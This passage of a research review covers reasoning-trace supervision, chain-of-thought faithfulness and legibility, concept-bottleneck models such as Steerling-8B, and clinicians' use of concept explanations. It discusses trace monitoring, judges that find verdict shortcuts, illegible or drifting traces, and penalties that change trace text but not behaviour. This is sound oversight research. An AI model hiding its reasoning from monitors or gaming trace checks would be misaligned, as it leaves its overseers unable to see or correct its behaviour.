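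An inequality shows when the method should work. Let $Z$ be the judge's written reasoning, $Y$ the true step labels, $D$ the true verdict, and $R$ what the network has computed before it starts writing. If $P_e$ is the share of wrong verdicts and $H_b$ is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with that probability, then

$$I(Z;Y\mid R)\;\ge\; H(D\mid R)-H_b(P_e)-H(D\mid Y,R).$$

The left side is the information that the written reasoning must contain about the steps. Suppose the two verdicts are equally likely before the judge writes anything (1 bit of uncertainty) and 5% of its final verdicts are wrong (0.29 bits). In mathematics, where the step labels almost determine the verdict, they might leave 0.1 bits of uncertainty about it, in which case the reasoning must contain at least 0.61 bits about the steps. If the labels leave 0.7 bits, the minimum is close to zero.

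The second case resembles agent tasks, where a model can fail by leaving out an action without taking any wrong step. In these tasks, the training improved three models' accuracy in finding the first error by only 2.5 to 5.4 points on average. One older model got better at verdicts on mathematics while its step-checking first improved and then declined, apparently because it had found a shortcut to the verdict. A judge that is accurate on outcomes can therefore still label steps incorrectly.

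### What outcome rewards do to the trace

Reinforcement learning on checked answers has become a standard part of language-model training, according to *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026). *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a 2026 survey, describes learned judges, including ones that score individual steps, as a possible supplement when outcome checks give too little feedback. Some methods it covers derive step rewards from outcome labels, which avoids the cost of human labelling.

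Yu and colleagues measured how answer-only rewards affect a model's reasoning traces. Their first measure cuts the trace off at successive points and records how far the probability of the final answer is from its probability given the full trace. A score near zero means the model's answer was already fixed before it wrote the trace. The second measure removes the answer from the trace and gives the rest to another model to solve the problem, once with the question and once without it. The trace counts as sufficient if the second model gives the same answer both times.

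Researchers trained a three-billion-parameter model on 40 kinds of puzzle and calculation. The reasoning trace's influence on the answer fell in 19 of the 40 tasks, and its sufficiency fell in 17. On tasks where both ended up low, training the model to answer without a trace gave similar accuracy, so the model probably never needed the trace for those tasks.

On eight tasks with low scores, the researchers fine-tuned the model on 64 traces from a stronger model before reinforcement learning. By the end of training, about 65% of the model's traces were sufficient, compared with less than 10% without the examples, and the traces had more influence on the answers. Adding either measure to the reward also improved the traces, with about the same accuracy as training on answers alone. But a sufficient trace can still contain errors, and these experiments tested the model on the same kinds of task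 it was trained on.

A step judge can't reliably fill this gap, because the text of a step only partly shows whether the step affected the answer. Du and colleagues measured each step's importance by its advantage, and called a step consequential if it changed the chance of the model's final answer by more than ten percentage points. Only about 2% of steps met this threshold in a small model without extended reasoning. The researchers then trained other models to identify these steps from the text.

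In solutions with wrong answers, 55% to 60% of the steps these models ranked in the top 0.5% were consequential, compared with only 8% to 16% in solutions with right answers. Measurement noise would have limited even a perfect judge to roughly 61% and 72%, respectively. On competition problems from a dataset not used in training, the models again did much better on wrong answers than on right ones.

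A step can also be necessary without being consequential in this sense. The pencil problem needs 5 × 8 = 40, but if the solver would always write that, the step doesn't change its chance of reaching any particular answer. A step judge can therefore correctly label a step valid, but that label may reveal little about why the model gave its answer. There is also a risk that penalizing the content of a trace changes the text but not the model's behaviour.

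## Evidence from released language models

Process supervision acts on the text a model writes, which may not show how the model reached its answer. The company Guide Labs instead builds named concepts into the model itself. Its Steerling-8B, which it described in August 2026, is a language model with eight billion parameters and 33,732 named concepts, compared with 112 in the bird classifiers.

### A language model built on named concepts

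*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) explains where the concepts come from. A language model tagged passages of text with topics, software grouped similar tags, and a language model named most of the resulting concepts, such as "academic and commercial publishing". A smaller model then labelled about 11 billion passages of training text.

In a blind test, people rated how well each concept's name fitted the words typical of that concept. Machine-written names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other people averaged 3.50. The labels on individual passages were less convincing, as a judge model rated the relevance of the assigned concepts at an average of 2.94 out of 5 for passages outside the labelling model's training data.

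An ordinary language model computes a list of numbers $h$, and its last layer turns $h$ into a score, or *logit*, for every token it could write. Steerling-8B first splits $h$ into three parts:

$$h=\hat k+\hat u+\varepsilon.$$

Here $\hat k$ adds up the named concepts, each weighted by how strongly the model detects it, and $\hat u$ does the same for 101,196 unnamed concepts that the model learned by itself. The remainder $\varepsilon$ is whatever the concepts miss. The last layer is linear, so the logit of token $y$ splits in the same way, with $W_y$ as the token's list of weights:

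$$\text{logit}(y)=W_y\cdot\hat k\;+\;W_y\cdot\hat u\;+\;W_y\cdot\varepsilon.$$

A user can therefore see exactly how much each concept added to a token's score. But the sum would be exact even if the concepts were wrong. If the model wrongly detects "publishing", the remainder changes by the opposite amount and the last layer still receives the same $h$. The remainder can carry any shortcut that $h$ contains.

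Training drops the remainder at random to discourage the model from relying on it. When the researchers removed it entirely from a smaller model, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, was about 31% instead of 36%, so they kept the remainder.

In the instruction-tuned version of Steerling-8B, concepts supply 89% of the total size of the logit contributions, but this figure combines named and unnamed concepts. For example, if named concepts contributed 2 to a logit, unnamed concepts 6 and the remainder 1, the figure would be 89%, but a person could read only the 22% that came from named concepts.

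### What the named concepts cost

Madsen and colleagues trained a series of smaller models with and without the concept layer, on the same data, over a thousandfold range of computing power. They conclude that the concepts reduce performance by a small amount that stays the same as models scale. In their fits, the loss of the concept models even falls slightly faster as computing power grows. They attribute this to the smallest models, whose performance the concept library reduces most. The library makes up about 89% of all parameters when the rest of the model has 10 million, but only 4% in Steerling-8B. The result therefore depends partly on keeping the library the same size, and performance might drop more in a larger model with proportionally more concepts.

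Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven standard benchmarks, about a tenth lower than the 57.8% average of six open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The gap was wider after instruction tuning, when Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on a partly different set of six benchmarks, about a quarter lower than the 45.4% average of five comparable models. The models also differ in their training data and methods, so neither gap measures the accuracy lost to the concepts alone. Guide Labs has a commercial interest in that loss being small, since it offers Steerling-8B to users through a product called Clarity.

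These comparisons use average benchmark scores and loss on text from the training collection, so they don't test whether named concepts help when a familiar cue stops working. The smaller pairs of models would suit such a test because the models in each pair differ mainly in the concept layer.

### Correcting medical errors through concepts

If a model's concepts mean what their names suggest, changing them should correct its mistakes. In March 2026, before Guide Labs published its full account of Steerling-8B, Basu, Patel and colleagues tried this with the model in *Interpretability without actionability*. The model had to recognize hazards, such as a dangerous drug interaction, in 400 descriptions of patients and messages from them.

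The model detected 47 and missed 85 of the 132 hazards a physician had written for the test. For each case, the researchers picked the 20 concepts most associated with detecting that type of hazard and set them to new values. They also changed random concepts as a control.

| Change | Missed hazards corrected, of 85 | Correct detections lost, of 47 |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts set to zero | 17 | 25 |
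| Hazard concepts set to high values from successful cases | 19 | 24 |
| Random concepts set to zero | 26 | 29 |

All three changes did more harm than good, and the difference between hazard concepts and random concepts was not statistically significant. A program that ignored the text and reported hazards at random, at the model's original rate of 36%, would have corrected about 30 misses and lost about 30 detections. Changing random concepts therefore did little better than replacing the model's answers with guesses. Some of the changed answers may come from random sampling rather than from the concepts, because Basu and colleagues mention switching sampling off only for steering tests on another model, Qwen 2.5.

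Qwen has no named concepts, but the researchers partly corrected it by adding a direction to its internal state. This fixed 19 of 79 misses but lost 4 of 65 detections. They computed the direction from the difference between the hazards Qwen detected and those it missed, then tested it on the same cases, which probably inflated the result. They also report that a simple classifier using Qwen's internal state separated hazards from harmless cases almost perfectly. But 132 of the 144 hazards were written for the test, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real messages, so the classifier could have got many cases right from the writing style.

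The test may also be unfair to Steerling-8B. Basu and colleagues describe its concepts as medical, but only about 8% of the library falls under medicine. They also replaced the concept values directly, whereas Guide Labs adds a concept's direction to earlier layers and has since trained the model to respond to this. Before that training, Madsen and colleagues found that about a third of less common concepts never became active, however strongly they steered the model toward them. Further training that included steering raised the score for expressing a chosen concept from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2. That score measures whether the text takes up a topic, which is easier than correcting a medical judgment.

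### Sparse features without human names

*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, July 2026) describes a bottleneck that restricts a model without using human concepts. It lets only a few of many possible features be active at a time, and nobody decides in advance what the features mean. The researchers estimate that a 1.3-billion-parameter model of this kind costs 8 to 14 times as much to train as an ordinary model of similar ability.

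The ordinary models were trained to almost the same loss on familiar text as the bottleneck models, which is a good starting point for comparing robustness. All the models were trained on educational web pages, and one test used the Pile, a more varied collection of text. Three of the four bottleneck models predicted this text slightly better than the ordinary ones, with perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) 2% to 7% lower. The fourth was about 2% worse. However, the bottleneck models were trained on 20 billion tokens and the ordinary ones on only 2 to 3 billion, so the extra training text could explain the gains.

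### Models that write unreadable traces

Developers have released many more models that write reasoning traces than models with named concepts. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) compares 14 models that write such traces. R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters into their traces, then gave coherent final answers. Claude models wrote more legible traces. Among models trained in the same way, larger ones tended to write less legible traces.

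Traces also became less legible as questions became harder. This is a problem for oversight because people would most want to check a model's reasoning on hard questions. But hard questions are not necessarily out of distribution, and they may lead to longer traces with more room for odd text.

Jose tested whether models use the unreadable parts of their traces by cutting the traces off at a legibility threshold and having the models answer from what was left. Accuracy fell by 53%. This suggests that the models were using the unreadable text, but cutting a trace short may also remove calculations that a reader could have followed. A useful control would remove the same amount of legible text from the end of equally long traces. Another would replace only the unreadable passages and keep the trace at its full length.

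### Using one model's trace in another

If a trace contains usable reasoning, it should help other models too. In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) gave some models' traces to other models, after removing any sentence that stated the answer. On 100 medical calculations, sharing a trace raised agreement between the models from 25% to as much as 66%.

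Models given the same reasoning trace often agreed on wrong answers. GPT-OSS-20B was right 43% of the time with its own trace, but only 24% of the time with a much weaker model's trace. The weaker model improved from 14% to 34% with a trace from QwQ. These results show that a trace influences the answer of the model reading it, which can happen whether or not the trace's steps are valid. In a calculation, the last intermediate result may also nearly reveal the answer.

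Reinforcement learning increased this influence in both models that Pal and colleagues trained. When other models were given traces from a small Llama model, the training raised their agreement from 25% to 46% and their accuracy from 25% to 44%. With traces from a small DeepSeek model, agreement rose from 11% to 39%, but accuracy stayed at about 30%. In a survey of 15 researchers, respondents preferred the kinds of trace that produced more agreement, although the survey compared only four kinds. A trace that people find clear may therefore also be effective at spreading mistakes to other models.

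*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* uses a stricter test, which measures how early in a trace a weak model can take over and finish the problem. The researchers collected 84,396 traces from 12 models on mathematics, science and logic questions. They then gave two small models longer and longer openings of these traces, using only problems that all 12 models had solved.

More accurate models tended to write less helpful traces, with a correlation of −0.39 that hardly changed when the researchers controlled for length. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 and ranked eleventh for helpfulness, perhaps because a strong model can skip steps that a weak one needs. The pattern has clear exceptions, such as Kimi-K2-Thinking, which ranked third for accuracy and first for helpfulness.

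R1 and QwQ ranked third and fourth for helpfulness, although Jose had found that both often wrote illegible traces. These results are compatible because the questions and measures differed. They suggest that a trace can be hard for a person to read and still contain most of the steps another model needs.

### Are traces readable by default?

Researchers disagree about why some models write readable traces and others don't. Some expect reinforcement learning that rewards answers to shift the meanings of words unless developers work to prevent this. Others think models keep writing more or less human language if training starts from good examples, and that strange traces are a sign of faulty training.

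OpenAI's o3 model is the main evidence for the first view. Its traces contained phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions", and the word "overshadow" appeared in them up to 60,000 times as often as in ordinary web text. Traces from before o3's safety training were much less repetitive, but some words in them already had new senses. Apollo Research later found that 0.55% of the reasoning tokens in OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% in GPT-5.

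People who hold this view also discount Claude's readable traces. Anthropic has said that it trained the traces of earlier Claude models directly, and later models learned from those traces before reinforcement learning. In some training episodes, the system that graded answers also received the traces by accident.

The other side points out that traces from DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and several other families look much more like ordinary English than o3's, even though some of these models are more capable. When these models use shorthand, they seem to have learned it from people. DeepSeek V3.2, whose training penalizes long traces, shortened "dog" to "Dg" and "fish" to "Fs" in one puzzle. But "dog" and "fish" are single tokens for this model, and each abbreviation takes two. One passage in this shorthand had 92 tokens and would have had 89 with the words written out. A language invented to save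 tokens should not use more of them, so the model was more likely imitating hurried human notes. A Chinese phrase in another trace contained a typing error that people make when they enter characters by their sound.

DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on readable examples to correct the problems of R1-Zero, but R1's illegibility score in the 14-model study was almost as high as R1-Zero's (4.30 compared with 4.59). Either the examples helped little or the measurement is unreliable. Some people who have read many R1 traces suspect the measurement, because they found nearly all of them easy to follow.

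The evidence can't settle the dispute while companies keep most of their training methods private. One side can attribute any readable model to undisclosed pressure toward readability, and the other can attribute any unreadable model to bad training. Such pressure can also have the opposite effect. OpenAI's safety training for o3 included examples of reasoning, but it apparently made the repetition worse. Theory shows only that training on answers allows language to drift, so it doesn't settle the dispute either.

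### Why these observations can't isolate legibility

Jose finds that larger models tend to be more accurate and, within the same kind of training, to have less legible reasoning. Comparing models could therefore make illegible reasoning look useful. Jose also finds that harder questions produce less legible traces and more wrong answers, so comparing questions could make illegible reasoning look harmful. Both patterns could appear even if legibility had no effect on accuracy.

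Released models also differ in their starting data, reinforcement learning and trace length, any of which could affect both how they write and how well they generalize. A better experiment would train copies of one model on the same problems with the same compute, and vary only how strongly the reward favours readable traces. It would keep the traces equally long and test every copy on both familiar and shifted problems.

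## What follows for designing systems that people can oversee

A developer may train a model on human concepts to make it more accurate on unfamiliar inputs, or to let people see and correct its mistakes. A design can provide either benefit without the other, though researchers often treat them as one.

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict both a diagnosis and the features that dermatologists use to tell melanomas from moles. On images from a clinic left out of training, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on melanomas and on moles) was 76.9%, compared with 77.1% for an ordinary network. The concept training therefore brought no gain at the new clinic, but it did help doctors. The balanced accuracy of 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% when they saw only the AI's diagnosis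 and 82.7% when they also saw its explanations. They always saw the images without explanations first, so memory may have contributed to the improvement. The images also came from the ordinary test set, so the study doesn't show whether the explanations would help at the new clinic.

These doctors could see reasons for a diagnosis, but correcting a reason would not have changed the diagnosis. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier version of the system, a strict bottleneck that diagnosed melanoma if it detected at least two melanoma features. It could learn only from images with feature labels, and the researchers later judged that this made it generalize too poorly. They gave the diagnosis its own output, which could also learn from images without those labels. By contrast, the prototype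 ensembles of To and colleagues improved robustness with prototypes that were never meant to be readable.

### A skin classifier moves to a new hospital

*Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification* (He, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested two bottleneck models that used 22 concepts to tell malignant from benign skin conditions. On a second collection of images, with more varied skin tones and rarer diseases, one model's accuracy fell from 75.3% to 65.7% and the other's from 77.7% to 62.9%. These figures don't show which part of either model needs repair.

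Suppose a hospital adopts a classifier of this kind. Its staff can measure three things on the same sample of patients: the accuracy of the answers, the accuracy of the concepts, and the accuracy of the answers after dermatologists have corrected every concept. The invented figures below show how to interpret the results.

| Situation | Answers | Concepts | Answers after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
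| Old hospital | 84% | 90% | 88% |
| New hospital, all is well | 83% | 89% | 87% |
| New hospital, detectors failed | 66% | 70% | 87% |
| New hospital, concepts no longer determine the answer | 66% | 89% | 68% |
| New hospital, side channel dominates | 66% | 70% | 67% |

If correction restores the accuracy, the final stage still works and the detectors need repair. For example, different lighting might make redness harder to detect. When Choi and colleagues adapted their models, realigning the concept scores helped most on corrupted photographs and on tissue slides from a new hospital.

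If the concepts are right but the answers stay wrong, either the list of concepts is incomplete or the relation between concepts and diagnosis has changed. To find out which, the staff can refit the final stage on the true concepts of some new patients and test it on others. If accuracy recovers, the relation had changed. *SkinCon* (2023), which introduces a set of skin images with concept labels, includes an example of a relation that could well change between hospitals. In a model built on these concepts, "scar" counted as evidence that a lesion was benign, although recurrent skin cancers appear near the scars of earlier operations. At a hospital with many returning cancer patients, this model could detect every scar correctly and still classify recurrent cancers as benign.

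If many concepts are wrong and correcting them hardly changes the answers, the model may be getting most of its information through a side channel. The same results could appear if the concept detectors failed and the relation between concepts and correct answers changed. To tell these cases apart, the staff can keep a patient's true concepts and substitute the side-channel values from another patient's image. If many answers change, the model relies on the side channel. A side channel can also keep the answers accurate while the concepts fail, so testing only the answers would miss the false explanations.

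These measurements can be imprecise or misleading. With 200 patients, an accuracy of about 70% has a margin of error of roughly plus or minus six points. A high average concept accuracy can also hide errors in a few important concepts. A card-game model in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) got 96.4% of concepts right but only 81.3% of answers. Experts also disagree about what they see. In the 2024 study by Chanda and colleagues, the features that two clinicians chose for the same image had an average overlap of 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. Several dermatologists should therefore label each image, or the third measurement may reflect one person's habits.

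He and colleagues offer a partial repair that needs only a few images with diagnoses. They compare each concept's score with its usual range, switch off concepts whose scores look abnormal for most diagnoses, and double others that seem too weak. With eight images per diagnosis, this recovered about half of the lost accuracy in both models and lowered accuracy on the original data by less than one point. Fine-tuning on the same images recovered less and lowered accuracy on the original data by about 14 and 9 points. On one set of blood-cell images, however, fine-tuning one of the models worked far better than adjusting its concepts (75.7% accuracy compared with 55.0%, with four images per class). The researchers didn't report concept accuracy on the new images, so the gains don't show that the concept scores became more accurate.

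### Do people decide better with concepts?

Experiments that correct every concept show what an ideal user could achieve. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested 705 people recruited online: 363 judged whether emails were fraudulent, and 342 classified sparrows as one of two species. Each person judged ten items, eight of which the model classified correctly. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four levels of support, two of which displayed six concepts.

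| Task | No help | Model's answer | Answer and concepts | Answer and correctable concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| Sparrows | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |

Both groups with concepts did significantly better than people without help, but neither did significantly better than people who saw only the model's answer. Most of the benefit on emails therefore came from the answer. On sparrows, the answer alone did not help significantly, so the concepts may have contributed more.

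When the model was wrong, the results were mixed. On emails, people who saw the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the answer. On sparrows, people who could correct the concepts were right 60% of the time. Judging from the overall figures, people without help got roughly 70% of those photographs right, so the model may have misled people even when they could see its concepts, although this difference was not statistically significant.

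About a third of the people who could correct concepts never did so. On sparrows, people changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the right ones. On emails, where the concepts included "time pressure" and were more a matter of opinion, the figures were 22% and 9%. Those who made at least one correction on sparrows averaged 86%, significantly more than the 79% averaged by people who saw only the answer. But these people chose to make corrections and may have been more careful. Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole gap, because leaving out the people who made no corrections made no difference on emails. They also picked sparrow photographs in which every concept was clearly visible, and a hospital can't select its patients that way.

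Furby and colleagues studied 12 dermatology clinicians, who each diagnosed ten images with a model that was right on seven of them. Seven of the clinicians made 93 changes to concepts, only 14 of which changed the model's diagnosis. Those who made changes were right 78.6% of the time, and the others 78.0%. With so few clinicians, the study could have missed a useful effect.

The same researchers had 104 people play blackjack with advice from a model. For half of them, the model had learned from cards whose aces and sevens looked different from those in the game, a small distribution shift. People's changes to the model's concepts often made the concepts more accurate, but made the model's advice more accurate only in the shifted version, and not consistently. This fits the hospital example, where correction helps if the detectors have failed and the final stage still works. Correcting the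 concepts did not significantly improve people's own decisions.

In the 2024 study by Chanda and colleagues, 116 clinicians averaged 72.3% accuracy when shown the model's diagnosis and 73.2% when also shown its features, which was not a significant difference. With the features, their confidence rose by about 12% and their trust in the system by about 18%. They also agreed with wrong diagnoses more often (67.9% vs. 63.0%), though this difference could be due to chance. Greater trust without greater accuracy would be especially harmful at a new hospital, where more of the diagnoses are wrong. The 2025 version showed only its most confident explanation and did improve accuracy, so presentation may matter. Of all these experiments, only the card game deliberately included a distribution shift.

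### Choices for developers

Developers should choose concepts that will keep their meaning and their relation to the answer under the changes they expect. "Scar" is risky if the new hospital treats different patients, and colour is risky if it uses different cameras. Medical importance is a useful guide, but it doesn't guarantee stability. Pang, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Clinical Knowledge into Concept Bottleneck Models*, asked a pathologist which concepts matter for each type of white blood cell. They trained a model so that removing a concept changed its prediction more when the pathologist considered that concept important. On two unfamiliar image collections, F1 scores rose from 66.3 to 70.5 and from 54.5 to 58.4. Random rankings gave 67.4 and 52.7, so the pathologist's knowledge seems to have mattered.

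On skin images, Pang and colleagues report gains of about one to four points. But when He and colleagues applied the same method to skin images, both of their models did slightly worse on the unfamiliar collection than they did without the method. One of their blood-cell models fell from 37.4% to 16.7% accuracy on an unfamiliar collection. The case for choosing concepts by stability therefore rests mostly on the theory and on examples like the scar. A direct test would be to train models on stable and unstable concepts of equal medical importance.

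Concepts should also be easy for the user to check, since people corrected visible bird features more reliably than the tone of an email. An interface could ask the user to confirm the few concepts that most affect the answer, which might draw corrections from the third of people who never make them. This would need testing, because extra questions take time.

Designers can also train the detectors on separate data that doesn't contain the expected shortcut. The main evidence for this is KnoBo's results, which don't isolate the effect of separate data. Still, the precaution makes sense whenever one hospital supplies most of the cases of a disease.

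A side channel may be worth having if the concept list is incomplete. But developers should measure how much the model's answer depends on it both before and after a distribution shift, because a test on familiar images can't reveal leakage poisoning.

Developers of language models should test whether traces are legible and valid on the same shifted problems they use to test accuracy. In the iGSM experiments, right answers came with invalid derivations far more often on long problems than on short ones, so checking only short problems would have underestimated how often this happens on long ones, where people need the trace most.

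Whether developers should reward readable traces depends on what the traces are for. If people use a trace to catch misbehaviour, developers should avoid rewarding or penalizing its content, because doing so may change the text without changing the behaviour. They can instead fine-tune the model on readable examples before reinforcement learning, as Yu and colleagues did. If the text is an explanation for a customer or a student, rewarding clarity is less risky, as long as the developer keeps a separate, unrewarded trace for monitoring.

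### Constrain the model or interpret it afterwards?

The best argument for imposing concepts during training is that a strict bottleneck guarantees that the model's answer depends only on the concept scores. A doctor who changes a score can therefore see exactly how the answer changes. Methods that interpret a finished model give no such guarantee.

A common way to interpret a trained model is to produce a heat map of the pixels that most affected its answer. Chanda and colleagues (2024) describe how such a map can mislead. If it highlights the lower left of a lesion, the doctor looks there, finds a suspicious feature and assumes that the model used it. But the same area may also contain a ruler or a surgeon's pen mark, and the map doesn't show which of these affected the answer. A named feature at least gives the doctor something specific to check. Constraining the model during training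 also acts before it has learned a shortcut, whereas interpretation has to find the shortcut later.

Interpreting an unconstrained model also has strong advantages. It requires no concept labels, doesn't reduce accuracy and works on models already in use. It can reveal cues that nobody would have thought to list as concepts, such as the compression marks that ProtoPNet learned. A bottleneck is limited to the concepts its designers thought of, and it guarantees only how the answer is computed from the concept scores. It doesn't guarantee that the "red breast" score detects a red breast, so people still have to inspect the detectors after training. Some researchers argue that thorough testing at several hospitals can establish reliability without explanations. Chanda and colleagues agree that such testing matters but think that doctors also need to understand individual decisions.

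A strict concept bottleneck is a reasonable choice when a short list of checkable concepts contains nearly everything the answer requires. The knee x-ray task came close, since radiologists already grade arthritis from the measurements that the model predicts. A bottleneck is especially reasonable there if a radiologist will review each case. For a general-purpose language model, no short list would be enough, and a long one is hard to check. Developers of such models have more reason to leave the computation unconstrained, study it with several methods, and test any suspected shortcut by changing the input and seeing whether the answer changes.
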